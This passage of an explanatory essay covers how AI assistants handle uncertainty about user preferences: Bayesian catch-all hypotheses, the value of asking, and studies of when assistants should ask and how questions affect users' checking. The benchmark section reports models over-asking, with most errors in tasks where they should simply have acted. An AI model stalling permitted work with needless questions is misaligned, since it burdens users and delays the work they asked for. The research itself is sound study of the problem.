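Designers can also add a "none of these" hypothesis, which keeps some probability for explanations that nobody has listed. Bayes' rule can use it only if it makes predictions. One simple version assumes that she takes the slow flight at a fixed rate for unknown reasons, and treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. It gives ten slow bookings out of ten a chance of 1 in 11, about twice the 4% under the £10 hypothesis. If the "none of these" hypothesis starts with a probability of 1%, that probability rises to 4% after ten slow bookings in a row, 34% after twenty and 89% after thirty.

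That is the right direction, because the assistant becomes less sure that it understands her as evidence against its model accumulates. But the result depends on what the designers make the catch-all predict and on what the competing hypotheses predict. If the assistant had assumed a β of 0.1, ten slow bookings would have lowered the catch-all's probability from 1% to 0.2%.

Naming the right explanation works better. If the assistant starts with a 1% probability that she can book only the slow flight, the same ten bookings raise it to 32%, and twenty raise it to 91%. But this requires someone to think of fare caps beforehand.

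A wider model class can help even when no one has identified the exact error. Zhang and colleagues simulated a person whose preferences didn't follow the standard formulas for values and treatment of probabilities, and compared those formulas with flexible curves made of straight segments. The flexible curves came closer to the true value function at every number of questions tested, from 10 to 50. For the treatment of probabilities, they were better only after about 35 to 40 questions. So the wider class needs more evidence, and a user may not want to answer 40 questions about bets. It also assumes prospect theory, so it could exclude the true preferences of someone who chooses in another way.

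### What doubt is worth

The assistant's doubt about a preference helps the traveller only if it changes what the assistant does. For example, it may affect whether the assistant asks her what an hour is worth, and the value of asking can be calculated.

Before it has seen any bookings, the assistant assigns a probability of one half each to £10 and £40 an hour. The fast flight is better for her by £25 on average, so the assistant would book it without asking. If it asks first and she says £10, it will switch to the slow flight and save her £50. If she says £40, it will still book the fast flight. The question is therefore worth half of £50, or £25.

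After the ten bookings, the assistant plans to book the slow flight. The question matters only if she says £40, which would gain her £100. The assistant puts the probability of that answer at 1 in 75 million, so it values the question at about a ten-thousandth of a penny. In fact she would say £40, so the question would be worth £100 to her.

The value of asking falls quickly, from £14 after the first slow booking to £2.59 after the second and 43 pence after the third. If a question costs her £1 in time and irritation, an assistant that correctly weighs costs and benefits using its own probabilities will stop asking after three bookings. The false assumption that causes the error therefore also leads the assistant to calculate that checking for it isn't worthwhile.

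The remedies restore some of that reason. The table shows the position after ten bookings.

| What else the assistant allows for | Probability that an hour is worth £40 | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 in 75 million | Almost nothing |
| A 1% chance of "none of these" | 2% | £2 |
| A 1% chance that she could book only the slow flight | 16% | £16 |

The last two rows assume that, if the extra explanation is true, her bookings give no evidence of how she values her time. Even the crude catch-all makes a £1 question worth asking. If a designer had given it a starting probability of 0.1% instead of 1%, the question would not be worth asking, so these small probabilities deserve careful thought.

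### Knowing when not to ask

An assistant that asked about every uncertainty would be tiresome. Suppose the fast flight costs £120 and saves five hours for an extra £20. The traveller should take it whether she values an hour at £10 or £40, so the assistant has no reason to ask, even if it has no idea which is right.

*Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a rule. The assistant considers every complete set of preferences consistent with what it knows and lists the actions acceptable under each. If an action is on every list, the assistant should take it. If every list contains an action but no action is on all of them, it should ask about the preference that makes the difference. If no action meets the user's requirements, more questions about preferences won't help, so it should propose the least disruptive permitted change to the requirements.

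To test whether language models follow this rule, Li and colleagues built 4,320 tasks about allocating objects, scheduling meetings, choosing apartments and matching pairs. Each task had a counterpart with the same kind of uncertainty, but only one of the two required asking or changing something. In the preference tasks, for example, one comparison between two neighbouring items in a ranking was missing. A program worked out the correct decision for each task.

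GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, made the right decision in 92.57% of the tasks and got both halves of a pair right 85.56% of the time. Of its 321 errors, 303 came in tasks where it should have acted. Its error rate was 14% in those tasks and less than 1% in the others. Claude Sonnet 5 showed the same pattern, with 468 of its 551 errors in tasks where it should have acted. The older models that answered undetermined questions without noticing made nearly the opposite mistake.

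The wording of the task explains part of this. When Li and colleagues spelled out exactly what a response had to contain, in a separate set of 540 pairs, the share that Astra got right rose from 76.67% to 98.33%. If an assistant asks too many questions, its developer should check the instructions before concluding that it can't tell when to act.

Li and colleagues' rule has an advantage over the calculation in pounds because it does not use probabilities. An assistant that kept £40 an hour on its list would still ask the traveller after ten bookings, however improbable that value had become. But it would also ask many travellers who really do value an hour at £10, and would keep asking until something removed £40 from the list.

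The rule doesn't work when the true preference is missing from the list. In the benchmark, the task fixes which preferences are possible, so a model that applies the rule correctly always gets the right answer. A real assistant has to decide which preferences are possible. If it had struck out £40 after the third booking, as Zhang and colleagues' system struck out the true values, every remaining candidate would favour the slow flight, and the assistant would act if it followed the rule.

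### What questions do to checking

The calculation in pounds also assumes that a question takes only a little time and causes only a little irritation. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found another drawback. They randomly assigned half of their 180 participants to an assistant that asked two clarifying questions before it answered and half to one that answered straight away.

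Each participant worked through three everyday decisions, such as choosing an apartment or planning a trip to New York. Every decision had three parts, and each part combined a fixed requirement with a preference the participant could choose. For a smart lock, for example, the requirement was installation within a week, and the preference was whether to install it themselves or have someone else do it. The assistant asked about the preferences in two of the three parts and followed the participant's answers. For the remaining part, it picked an option at random without asking.

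Each participant saw three answers, of which one was correct and the other two each broke one requirement. For instance, a faulty answer might respect a participant's wish to install the lock personally but recommend one that would take two weeks to arrive. The requirements stayed on the screen, so anyone could find the fault by checking the answer against them.

| | No questions | Two questions |
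|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reviewing an answer | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Answers where the participant requested a change to suit a personal preference | 19% | 11% |

The last row shows that fewer people had to correct the assistant about what they wanted when it asked questions, which is the intended benefit of asking. The rise in accepted correct answers probably reflects the same benefit. But participants who had answered questions also accepted more of the faulty answers. They felt better understood and reported less need to double-check, although their general trust in the assistant did not differ significantly.

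The questions don't seem to have made people worse at telling good answers from bad ones. Participants accepted more of both when the questions were asked, and the gap between the two acceptance rates was 22 percentage points without questions and 24 with them. Acceptance of faulty answers rose from 39% to 52%, so asking would have to prevent about a quarter of faulty answers to keep the number accepted the same. It couldn't prevent any in the experiment, because Zheng and colleagues had set the number of faults in advance.

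The effect was strongest for the parts of the answer that the assistant had asked about. Among participants who answered questions, 60% accepted a faulty answer when the fault was in a part that a question had covered, compared with 43% when it was in the rest of the answer. They correctly described the fault in 23% of cases when a question had covered that part and in 37% when none had. Zheng and colleagues suggest that people may feel a topic is settled once they have discussed it, or may look less closely at text that reflects their own choice. Their data can't distinguish between these explanations.

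The planted faults were broken requirements, and the assistant never misread the preferences it had asked about. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people overlook misread preferences in the same way. People might notice a misread preference more easily, because a recommendation to hire an installer plainly contradicts "I'll do it myself", or less easily, because there is often nothing on the screen to compare the recommendation with. The decisions also had no real consequences, and people may check more carefully before they spend their own money.

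The result still matters for what an assistant asks. Suppose the traveller's assistant asks whether she wants a window or an aisle seat, then offers the slow flight with a window seat. She may feel understood and accept it, but the assistant will have learned nothing about her time. The question "Could you have booked the £200 flight?" takes no longer to answer and tests the assumption that caused the error. Zheng and colleagues suggest that assistants also show which parts of a recommendation depend on assumptions. The traveller's assistant could add "I assumed that you could have booked the faster flights", though nobody has yet tested whether users would read such a note.
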